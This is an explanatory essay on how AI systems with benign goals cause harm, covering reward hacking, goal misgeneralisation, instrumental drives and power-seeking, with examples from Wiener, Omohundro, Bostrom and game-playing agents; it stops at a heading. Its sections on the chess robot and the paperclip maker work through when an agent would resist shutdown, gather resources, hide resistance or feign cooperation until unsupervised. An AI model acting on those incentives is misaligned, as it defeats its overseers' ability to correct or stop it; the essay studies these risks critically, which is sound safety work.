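# Why AI systems with benign goals can still cause harm, and the case for analysing their risks before deployment

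## The claim and the terms it needs

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. One of its oldest arguments is that a system can hurt people even if it has a *benign goal*, one that designers and users would call harmless or useful when they state it, such as planning deliveries, sorting patients or answering customers. On this argument, a benign goal is little evidence of whether the system will cause harm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the point in a 1960 article. It matters more in practice now that companies sell AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on other computers with little human supervision.

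In their October preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that some of the mechanisms by which AI systems become dangerous do not require malevolence. They therefore hold that judging whether a particular system will behave dangerously requires evidence about its behaviour, capabilities, opportunities and safeguards. Despite the title, they do not estimate the probability of extinction, and most of their account of mechanisms applies equally well to small harms.

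### The argument in five steps

An invented example illustrates the argument. A landlord installs a program to run the electric heating in forty flats. He wants lower bills and nobody to be cold.

1. The program selects its actions by an *objective*, which is what a system is actually built, trained or told to maximise or achieve, as distinct from the purpose people have in mind. Here the objective is the lowest possible monthly bill.
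2. The objective differs from what people want, or is silent on the means. An electricity bill has no line for a shivering tenant.
3. A capable system finds actions that its designers did not foresee. The program may settle on leaving the north-facing bedrooms unheated, because they cost the most to warm.
4. Some of these actions do harm. In January a cold bedroom can make an old or sick tenant ill.
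5. So the harmlessness of the goal is no evidence that the system is harmless.

Every objective differs from human wishes in some respect, but most of these differences have no effect. Sienicki and Sienicki show which ones matter. Let H(x) be the value of a way of behaving, x, by the standards of the people concerned, and let S(x) be its score on the objective. If S(x) = aH(x) + b, where a is greater than zero and both a and b are the same for every x, then ranking behaviours by S gives the same order as ranking them by H, and a system that maximises S also does what people want. Harm becomes possible when the rankings differ at the top, so that people would reject a behaviour with the highest S.

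They also prove that if S and H never differ by more than ε for any behaviour open to the system, the behaviour with the highest S has an H within 2ε of the best available. This is because S can overrate that behaviour by at most ε and underrate the better alternative by at most ε. The bound requires S and H to be close on every behaviour open to the system, but designers compare them only on the behaviours they have thought of and tried. A landlord who tried the program in April, for example, would have seen low bills and warm flats. A capable system searches beyond the behaviours its designers have tried, and the gap between S and H may be far larger there.

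The word "some" makes step 4 a factual claim whose truth varies from system to system. An unforeseen action may be an improvement. For example, the program might warm the flats before dawn, when electricity is cheap, and please everybody. Step 5 is also slightly too strong if read strictly, because a benign goal does rule out one source of harm, a system built to do damage. But it does not affect steps 2 to 4, so knowing that a system's goal is benign is a poor substitute for finding out what the system does.

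### Omission, harmful means and the wrong lesson

An objective often causes harm because it leaves something out, usually because that thing is hard to measure. The landlord cannot measure comfort directly, so he might add a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, such as the reading of a thermometer in each hallway. The cheapest solution is then to heat only the hallways. This is *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The thermometer readings were a fair guide to comfort as long as nobody ran the heating just to raise them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that a correlation in past records does not show that maximising a proxy will maximise what it stands for.

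The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, an experiment in which human evaluators' approval was the proxy for correctness. Feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

A system can also cause harm through the means it uses to reach an acceptable objective. An *instrumental goal* is something, such as money, access or staying switched on, that a system pursues because it helps the system reach another goal. The heating program saves more if it can tell who is out, so access to the tenants' phone locations becomes useful to it, although nobody gave it the goal of watching people.

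If two plans differ only in their first move, a system that maximises an objective will favour the move with the higher expected score, regardless of side effects, unless the objective or a hard limit accounts for them. If a system gains new options without giving anything up, the best score it can reach cannot fall. This is why resources, access and continued operation are useful for so many different goals. Sienicki and Sienicki note that acquiring real resources requires giving something up, and that extra options may bring no improvement. They also note that an incentive in a mathematical model does not show that a trained system will act on it, let alone succeed.

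Logically, a harmful means is another omission, since the landlord could have written "and do not track the tenants" into the objective. The distinction is still worth keeping because we look for omissions by asking what the objective fails to count, and for harmful means by asking what would help the system reach it.

A *learning system*, whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback rather than rules written by a programmer, can also end up with a goal that nobody gave it. Suppose the landlord buys a heating program that was trained in flats whose tenants all worked office hours. The supplier gave it the right training signal, which was to heat when somebody is at home and save energy when nobody is. But in those flats, a lack of movement during the day always meant that nobody was home. The program may therefore learn to cut the heating whenever nothing moves during the day,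 and still score perfectly in training. If a nurse who works nights then moves in, the program will cut the heating while the nurse is asleep, leaving the bedroom freezing.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system trained with a correct signal learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions. The nurse's arrival is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a system and those in which they use it. In a program this simple, it is hard to tell a wrong goal from a wrong guess about who is at home. The difference becomes substantial in systems that plan, because they can pursue a wrong goal competently over many steps. Goal misgeneralisation also means that people cannot determine a system's goal from its training. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the reward that developers use in training,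 the instruction that a user gives later, and the objective that best describes what the system then does, all of which can differ.

### Misuse and malfunction

In misuse, a person supplies the harmful purpose. If the landlord tells the program to freeze out a tenant who is behind with the rent, it may work exactly as he intends. Making the program follow instructions faithfully does not prevent this kind of harm, so prevention requires limits on who may use the system and for what.

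Plain malfunction is a failure at the system's own task, as when a stuck sensor keeps the radiators on all night and raises the bill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines malfunction more broadly, as any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, and its chapter on malfunctions covers loss of human control as well as invented facts and faulty code. The narrower sense suits this argument better because it separates problems that need different remedies. Greater reliability would fix the stuck sensor, but it would make the program that heats only the hallways do so more consistently.

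Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe an older division of AI risks into misuse and accidents, where an accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. The accident class therefore includes omissions, harmful means, misgeneralised goals and stuck sensors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both classes direct attention to the last link in a chain of causes. Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. An analysis of the car's objective alone would have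 missed these causes.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much of the literature deals with unintended harm. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 published documents and sorts those with enough detail by cause. Of these, about 35% were intentional, about 35% were unintentional, defined as an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the rest were unclear. These figures measure how often writers list a risk, not how often the harm occurs. The repository also has separate categories for misuse, for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and for systems that lack capability or robustness.

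### Why the analysis comes before deployment

The five steps remove a reason for not checking whether the heating program will make anybody ill, but they do not imply that it will. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that the answer depends on evidence about the particular system. If they are right, somebody has to collect that evidence, and the remaining question is when to do it.

*Deployment* means putting a system where it can affect people or real systems, whether inside or outside the developer's company. Trying the heating program in the landlord's own office, with staff at their desks, counts as deployment. Developers often release ordinary software and fix it later. This is sensible for faults like a misplaced button, because the damage is small, slow and easy to undo. Damage from an AI system may be large, fast or hard to undo.

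Some harms cannot be undone. A tenant may not recover from a winter illness even if the landlord later fixes the program. A developer may also be unable to withdraw the system itself. Once the developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), anyone can keep a copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that the risks of such models spread internationally and irreversibly after release.

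Speed is a separate difficulty. Bengio and colleagues note that because agents act on their own, people find it harder to step in before a failure does damage. People need to detect a failure while they can still respond effectively. A landlord who reads the temperature log on Mondays learns too late that a tenant was cold on Saturday. New versions can also reach users faster than anyone can assess them.

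Copying also increases the harm a fault can do. A careless electrician ruins the heating in one flat, whereas a fault in the program is present in all forty on the same night. A fault in a large general-purpose system could reach far more people, since Bengio and colleagues put the number of users of such systems at almost a billion.

Finally, reading the code is not enough to tell how a learning system will behave. In a conventional program, a reviewer can find the line that turns the heating off. A learning system's code mostly describes how to adjust the weights during training, and the system's behaviour depends on the resulting weights. Researchers still understand the inner workings of large models poorly, so somebody has to run the system and watch it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do, such as running a heating controller for two weeks in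 an empty flat with a thermometer in every room.

The remaining terms come from safety engineering. A *hazard* is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a bedroom at nine degrees in January. A *risk* is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. In this example the harm is an elderly tenant's illness, and the risk depends on how often her bedroom gets that cold and how ill she might become. A *barrier* is anything that stops a hazard from becoming harm, such as a dial in each flat that overrides the program, or the Uber car's emergency brake before the engineers turned it off. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The landlord has one if he writes down why the program is safe enough for flats with a working dial and attaches the temperature logs.

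Test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. For example, a test in an empty flat leaves out the night nurse. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want assessment to continue after release, as tools, users and surroundings change. That seems right, but monitoring cannot replace testing before deployment when the harm cannot be undone or reaches every user at once. Casper and colleagues list fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release among their research priorities. They also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had been given stronger reasons to use them.

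## The bottle factory, the chess robot and the paperclip maker

Long before anyone could test an AI agent, writers used imagined machines to argue that a benign goal does not guarantee safety. The three best-known examples rest on very different assumptions about the machine. The oldest needs the weakest assumptions, since its machine does not plan at all.

### A factory that makes too many bottles

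In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The machinery works as intended, but the unsaleable bottles it makes may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The objective counts bottles made but not bottles sold. The omission does no harm while demand keeps up, so the owner has no reason to notice it. Once demand falls, his loss depends on how late he finds out. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and customers buy 6,000 (these figures are not Wiener's). If the owner checks the warehouse after a week, he finds 28,000 surplus bottles and slows the line, but if he first checks after six months, he finds about 730,000.

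Wiener's main concern was delay. Machines do some tasks much faster than people, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He therefore wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. He also saw that an off switch does not help an operator who does not know when to press it. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals from them about the position of his body.

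Wiener also used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The wish comes true by a means he would never have accepted. Wiener also expected that learning machines might control the launch of weapons. Their designers would have to train them on war games, since they could not use real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points, which would be only a proxy for the country's goals.

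Anyone analysing the bottle factory would have had to ask what "productivity" leaves out, how soon the owner would hear of a problem, and whether he could still stop the line in time. Wiener similarly concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere, they need to be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

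Wiener's evidence that machines can outperform their makers came from checkers. A simple program scored each possible move by adding up weighted features, such as the pieces gained and their mobility. A learning program also reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won. Wiener reports that such programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

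Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

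Wiener had already rejected this view in his article, but his and Samuel's positions on checkers are easy to reconcile. Everything Samuel's program did followed from its instructions and its games, yet it could still surprise him because a person cannot work out in advance everything that follows from a set of instructions. Samuel also allows for "subsidiary intentions", which are very close to instrumental goals. He therefore grants that a program can arrive at purposes nobody wrote down, and the later arguments depend on this.

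Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". The record up to 1981 supports him. But he also remarked that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 partly because he expected them always to be severely limited, and had not foreseen how fast and complex they would become. Wiener's 1960 warning was about machines too fast for people to interrupt, and few computers were that fast in 1981.

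### The chess robot, drive by drive

The bottle factory has no model of its owner, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, considered a machine that can predict what people will do and plan around them. The paper, published in conference proceedings in 2008, argues that advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain instrumental goals. Omohundro calls these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

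The argument applies to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, begins with self-improvement. Rewriting its own software is one of the most valuable things the chess robot can do, because a better search algorithm takes effort once and then helps in every later game. It is also one of the riskiest, because a rewrite that subtly changes the robot's goal would spoil every later game. The robot therefore has reason to model itself in detail and state its goal exactly before rewriting its software.

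Stating a goal exactly means deciding how to trade one outcome against another. Economists do this with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Preferences that do not fit such a function can lead an agent to waste resources. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He can drive in circles indefinitely, using up fuel without becoming better off by his own standards. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove such inconsistencies and behave more and more like the rational agents of economic theory.

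A system with a utility function has reason to protect it. If someone changes a chess robot so that it also plays checkers, it will play less chess. That outcome is worse by the robot's present goal, so it has reason to resist the change. Omohundro describes three exceptions, where a system may have reason to change its utility function. The function may refer to its own contents, or it may take up so much storage that the system would benefit from deleting part of it. A system may also gain by adopting a desire for revenge and letting its rivals know, since this deters attacks.

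How programmers define the goal also matters. The robot's memory may contain a register that counts its wins. If the goal is to maximise that number, the best plan is to increase it directly and stop playing chess, which is an example of specification gaming. If the goal is to win actual games, changing the register doesn't help.

Self-protection is the best-known drive. The chess robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has reason to stay on. A later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), points out that nothing in the chess goal counts against murder. If the robot predicts that its engineer will keep trying to unplug it, killing the engineer may be its best plan. It may also copy itself to other machines so that losing one copy matters less.

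The robot also benefits from having more resources, such as computing power and money for chess books and tutors, and from using what it has more efficiently. It could get these resources by breaking into computers or robbing banks. Omohundro compares the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, and he proposes to prevent it by building cooperative goals into such systems and by making and enforcing laws.

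All these drives rest on the same short inference. If a system's goal is to play good chess, staying on serves that goal, because the system can't play when it is switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, writes that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this. He notes that the inference does not apply to the goal of turning oneself off, but considers such "perverse" goals irrelevant to most real systems.

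### When resisting the off switch pays

Whether resisting shutdown serves the robot's goal depends on the chance of success, the number of wins at stake and the effort required. Suppose the robot can expect 50 more wins if it stays on and none if an engineer unplugs it for good. Resisting works with probability 0.1 and uses effort worth one win. The expected value of resisting is then 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 wins, and the value of complying is 0. A robot that maximises its expected number of wins will resist, even though it will fail nine times out of ten. With the same stakes and effort, resisting has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success is above 2%.

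Small changes to the case can reverse the result, or restore it:

| Case | Value of resisting, in wins | Value of complying, in wins | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 0 | Resist |
| The goal covers only the present game | 0.1 × 1 − 1 = −0.9 | 0 | Comply |
| Resisting carries a penalty worth 5 wins | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0 | Comply |
| Same penalty, but 500 wins at stake | 0.1 × 500 − 1 − 5 = 44 | 0 | Resist |
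| No penalty, and the engineer restarts the robot after a pause that costs one win | 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 49 − 1 = 48.1 | 49 | Comply |

If the robot's goal covers only the present game, it has too little at stake to justify the effort of resisting. A penalty for resisting works if it is worth more than 4 wins, but that threshold holds only for these stakes and this chance of success. If the same robot becomes strong enough to resist successfully half the time, resisting is worth 0.5 × 50 − 1 = 24 wins before any penalty, so a penalty of 5 is far too small. A penalty set by testing a weak system may therefore fail on a stronger one. The penalty must also apply whether or not anyone notices the resistance, because otherwise the robot has a reason to hide it.

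These sums assume that the robot's calculations include being unplugged, but Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that they would not. A chess program searches through chess positions, and its goal has meaning only within that search. More computing power would let it search further ahead but could not lead it to consider the power cable, because no chess move affects the cable.

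This is correct for ordinary chess programs, and it explains why even the strongest of them are harmless. Omohundro assumes that his robot's plans also include actions in the physical world. The disagreement is therefore about which actions and consequences a particular system takes into account, and its developers can examine this before they deploy it. An agent that can run commands on a computer has far more ways to affect its own operation than a program that can only choose chess moves.

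The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun make a different objection, that intelligence does not bring an urge to dominate. They argue that people have this urge because they evolved in competition with one another, whereas engineers build machines for a purpose. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) lists Pinker among the writers who see no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values and get around safeguards.

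Pinker and LeCun are right about the urge, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on it. The sums above count only games of chess, not survival, pride or power. The robot in the first row of the table resists because it would otherwise win fewer games. The objection works better against the assumption that a machine will have a lasting goal, since a system that answers one question and then stops has no future wins to protect.

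### The paperclip maker

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) takes the argument to its extreme by considering *superintelligence*, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first uses paperclips to show that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives, since its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible. Later he imagines that well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing its goals and give it this one. The machine then turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

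In Bostrom's original version of the paperclip maker, programmers trying to build a machine that would benefit everyone mistakenly give it the goal of making paperclips. Later writers often describe it instead as a machine that follows a harmless order too literally. Bostrom uses the example to show how much depends on getting the goal right the first time. A rational agent will usually not change its goal, and will try to stop others from changing it, if the change would make the present goal less likely to be achieved. He points out that the same tendency would also keep a friendly superintelligence friendly.

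*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) separates the reasoning into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental goals improve the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

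Bostrom qualifies each item on the list. An agent has reason to stay in existence only if its goal extends into the future, and software that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy. An agent with reliable expert advisers may gain little from more intelligence of its own. Better technology may not be worth the resources needed to develop it. Agents that cannot gather resources easily, or that face rivals as strong as themselves, may do better not to expand. These limits do not apply to the paperclip maker because Bostrom assumes that it has mature technology and no serious opponent. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the example famous, he calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage.

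Many people also find the story absurd because they think a machine clever enough to take over the Earth would surely understand that nobody wanted this many paperclips. Pinker and LeCun have made versions of this objection. Bostrom answers with the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine with this skill might know exactly what its makers meant, but that knowledge would change its behaviour only if its goal gave weight to their intentions.

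The answer shows that such a machine is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Developers can try to make a system's goal depend on what people mean, and then better understanding does help. Bostrom himself suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request.

Another suggestion is to ask for a fixed number of paperclips. Bostrom considers a machine with the goal of making 32. Once it has made them, it can become more certain that it has succeeded by counting them again, and then by inspecting each one more carefully. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before. But if checking has no downside for the machine and no other action serves its goal better, it will go on checking and may gather more resources to do so.

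The same difficulty affects the chess robot whose goal covers only the present game. Suppose it has just won and is 99% sure that the win counted. Staying on to make certain can gain it at most 0.01 of a win. If resisting the engineer still carries a penalty of one win, the value of resisting is 0.1 × 0.01 − 1, or about −1, and the robot complies. Without the penalty, the value is 0.001, so the robot resists. A limited goal is therefore safe only if the system also counts a penalty for further action.

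Bostrom's paper also warns testers that an agent may cooperate with people because cooperation is currently the best way to reach its goal. When its situation changes and it can do better without them, its behaviour may change at once. A test done while cooperation is still its best option would not reveal this. Anyone analysing the paperclip maker would have had to work out how it would behave once nobody could stop it, and no test under human control can fully recreate that condition.

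### Mathematical versions

These arguments rely on intuition about what an imagined machine would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to make them more rigorous with a mathematical model. They divide a universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent chooses an action in each region. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the feasible plan with the highest total score.

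An agent is indifferent to a region if its score is the same whatever happens there, but it can still have a reason to use that region. In an invented example, an agent makes paperclips in a factory and is indifferent to a meadow next door. With its own resources the factory can make 100 paperclips. If the agent covers the meadow with solar panels, it gets enough energy to make 130. A plan like this is called a "cheap lunch": the panels take some energy to build but eventually produce more than that.

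They prove that in such a case every optimal plan exploits the region. If the factory had no use for the extra energy, at least one optimal plan would still exploit the meadow, provided that building the panels did not take resources needed elsewhere. The system would be indifferent between that plan and any other optimal plan, so its choice would be left to chance.

Their third theorem covers an agent that does care about the meadow. Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of the meadow is worth 20 paperclips to the agent. Since 130 is more than 100 + 20, every optimal plan still exploits the meadow. If the difference were worth 40 paperclips, the theorem would no longer apply and the agent might leave the meadow alone. This generalises the chess robot's penalty, because an agent's concern for something protects it only if that concern outweighs what the agent could gain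 by using it.

The paper also contains a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit releases one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with four 0s but not about another region with four bits. If it uses only the first region, it must burn two 0s to change the other two, which leaves two 1s. If it burns the second region instead, it can change all four 0s to 1s.

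If the agent also cared about the second region, it would still interfere there, setting bits to 1 or burning them and leaving at most one 0. If people lived in that region and wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they would be unlikely to get it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer writers who expect powerful machines to be peaceful. Some argue that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. In the model, an agent does trade, but only while trade brings it more than taking what it wants. Others argue that a powerful machine would leave people alone because space contains so many resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that plentiful resources elsewhere do not make those on Earth worthless. An agent that could use both would leave the Earth alone only if exploiting it used up more resources than it yielded.

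The paper describes its theorems as simple, and their assumptions are strong. The agent finds the best possible plan, which in practice would require it to know almost everything about its surroundings. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent switching it off only crudely. The model is therefore better at predicting what the agent would do to the meadow than how it would respond to an off switch. The paper does not conclude that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous. It advises either not building powerful systems that maximise a score or choosing a score that gives them the right incentives towards people.

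Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, compare many possible goals in the same environment. They model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define a state's power roughly as the average reward an optimal agent could collect from that state onward, across many reward functions.

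In a small invented example of this reasoning, an agent stands at a junction where turning left switches it off permanently and turning right lets it choose one of three rooms to stay in. If the rewards for these four final states are drawn at random in the same way, each state is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is optimal for three quarters of the possible goals. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with suitable symmetries, optimal behaviour for most reward functions keeps more options open, and being switched off usually leaves none.

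"Most" here means most possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. In the example, being switched off is the best outcome under a quarter of the goals, and developers may aim for those. The theorems also describe optimal agents, and a trained system may be far from optimal. So the three quarters in the example is not the probability that a real system will resist being switched off.

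Two philosophers have examined what such results show. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices a rational agent would then be more likely to make. He finds that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later, but he finds no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), argues that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to take power from humanity.

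Both criticisms seem right about catastrophe. An agent that prefers three rooms to one is very far from controlling the world. The smaller harms in this literature, such as a ruined meadow or an ignored engineer, require much less power. But even for these, the theorems establish only an incentive. Researchers have begun to use experiments with simulated business agents to study whether trained systems act on it.

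### What survives the objections

The AI researcher Eray Özkural makes the broadest attack on this line of argument. In *Godseed* (2014), he argues that predictions of disaster depend on a long chain of doubtful assumptions. He says AI need not be an agent, because a program that only answers questions can be highly intelligent and has no goal beyond the correct answer. He adds that an agent need not be fully autonomous, and he thinks it very unlikely that a single system could improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

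His point about long chains is sound. Five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening, have about a 3% chance of all happening. This is a strong argument against being confident that a paperclip maker will destroy the world, but a much weaker one against the bottle factory example, which needs only an incomplete objective and an owner who finds out too late. His point that AI need not take the form of an agent is also weaker now that companies sell agents, although developers can still choose to build systems that do not act on their own.

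Özkural also accepts part of Omohundro's argument. He agrees that an autonomous agent with an open-ended goal will come into conflict with people over shared resources, especially in the long run, and that people may be harmed even if the programmers meant well. His remedies are to limit autonomy, add constraints and give systems goals that come to an end. Omohundro's claim covers only drives that nothing counteracts. The two differ mainly over how easy those drives will be to counteract. Omohundro wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that it is extremely hard, but that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. The 32 paperclips are an example of this.

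The argument still holds for a system that plans over a long period for a narrow objective, can act on the world outside its task, and loses no score when it harms people. Such a system has an incentive to keep itself running, gather resources and resist correction whenever doing so raises its score overall. This does not require malice, consciousness or a wish to survive. The incentive weakens or disappears if the objective ends soon, if the system has few actions available, or if harmful actions lower its score overall. These conditions depend on the particular system and its surroundings, so people can investigate them before deployment.

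## Two game-playing agents, one with a wrong reward and one with a wrong lesson

The chess robot and the paperclip maker are imaginary, but researchers have trained real systems on harmless goals and seen them do something else. Two of the best-known examples are agents that played video games. One was meant to race a boat, but its reward didn't measure how well it raced. The other was meant to collect a coin, and it learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward. Both results are old by the standards of the field, and neither agent could act outside its game.

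Both agents were trained with *reinforcement learning*, which works by trial and error. The agent acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Training therefore favours whatever earns reward, even if the designers wanted something else. It does not guarantee that the agent will adopt the reward as its own goal.

### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

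In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI used this score as the reward because it assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

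The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Circling can score more than racing. As an invented example, suppose the course has 40 targets worth one point each and takes two minutes to complete. If a circuit of the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds and earns three points, the boat can make 16 circuits in the same two minutes and score 48. Human players who want to win the race would never try this, so their scores would not reveal the problem.

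Google DeepMind (2020) explains the result as a fault in a *shaping reward*, which gives an agent points for steps towards a goal to help it learn faster. Such a reward can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based", which roughly means that it adds points for each gain in progress and subtracts the same number for each equal loss. A boat that got a point for every metre forward along the course and lost a point for every metre back would gain nothing from a full circle.

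Before the agent was trained, an analyst could have asked how high a boat can score without finishing the race. Answering this takes no knowledge of AI. The analyst has to notice that the targets reappear, look for places where several are close together, and work out the points per minute.

OpenAI suggested several remedies. An agent could learn by imitating people, most of whom would try to finish the race, or people could rate its play. Rating makes human approval part of the reward, which a system can also exploit. An agent could also learn the usual goal of a race from many similar games. But OpenAI warned that an agent trained on games where leaving the road carries only a small penalty might wrongly conclude that the same is true in a setting with higher stakes. This could happen even if the reward in the original games was correct.

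### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond a series of obstacles. Only collecting the coin earns a reward, so the game has no equivalent of the lagoon.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching it. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

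The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin's position never changed, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, and going right appears to be easier.

A success rate alone can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeats the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin in random positions, the agent still collected it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The trained agent was mostly picking up coins that happened to lie in its path, and its small advantage may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

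Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had learned to pursue instead of the coin. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing it a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, so different parts of one agent may learn different wrong goals.

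An analyst here needs to ask what was the same in every training level but could be different in use. The coin's position is an obvious answer once somebody asks, and moving the coin is an easy test. The repair was easy too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it.

Outside a simple game, this question is much harder to answer completely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that many features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a major war, and that developers cannot easily vary them all. It also describes a failure with worse results than missing a coin. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for a wrong one.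 During training, a second bot often visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent learned to follow it.

The researchers then replaced this guide with a bot that took a wrong route. The agent followed the bot and collected one penalty after another, even though its input included its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck. The agent did the most damage when its skills still worked, because it could then keep up with the wrong guide.

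Another team built this agent for a different purpose, so nobody had designed it to fail. Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to show the failure, and they acknowledge that such examples give little information about how often it happens in practice.

### Telling a wrong reward from a wrong lesson

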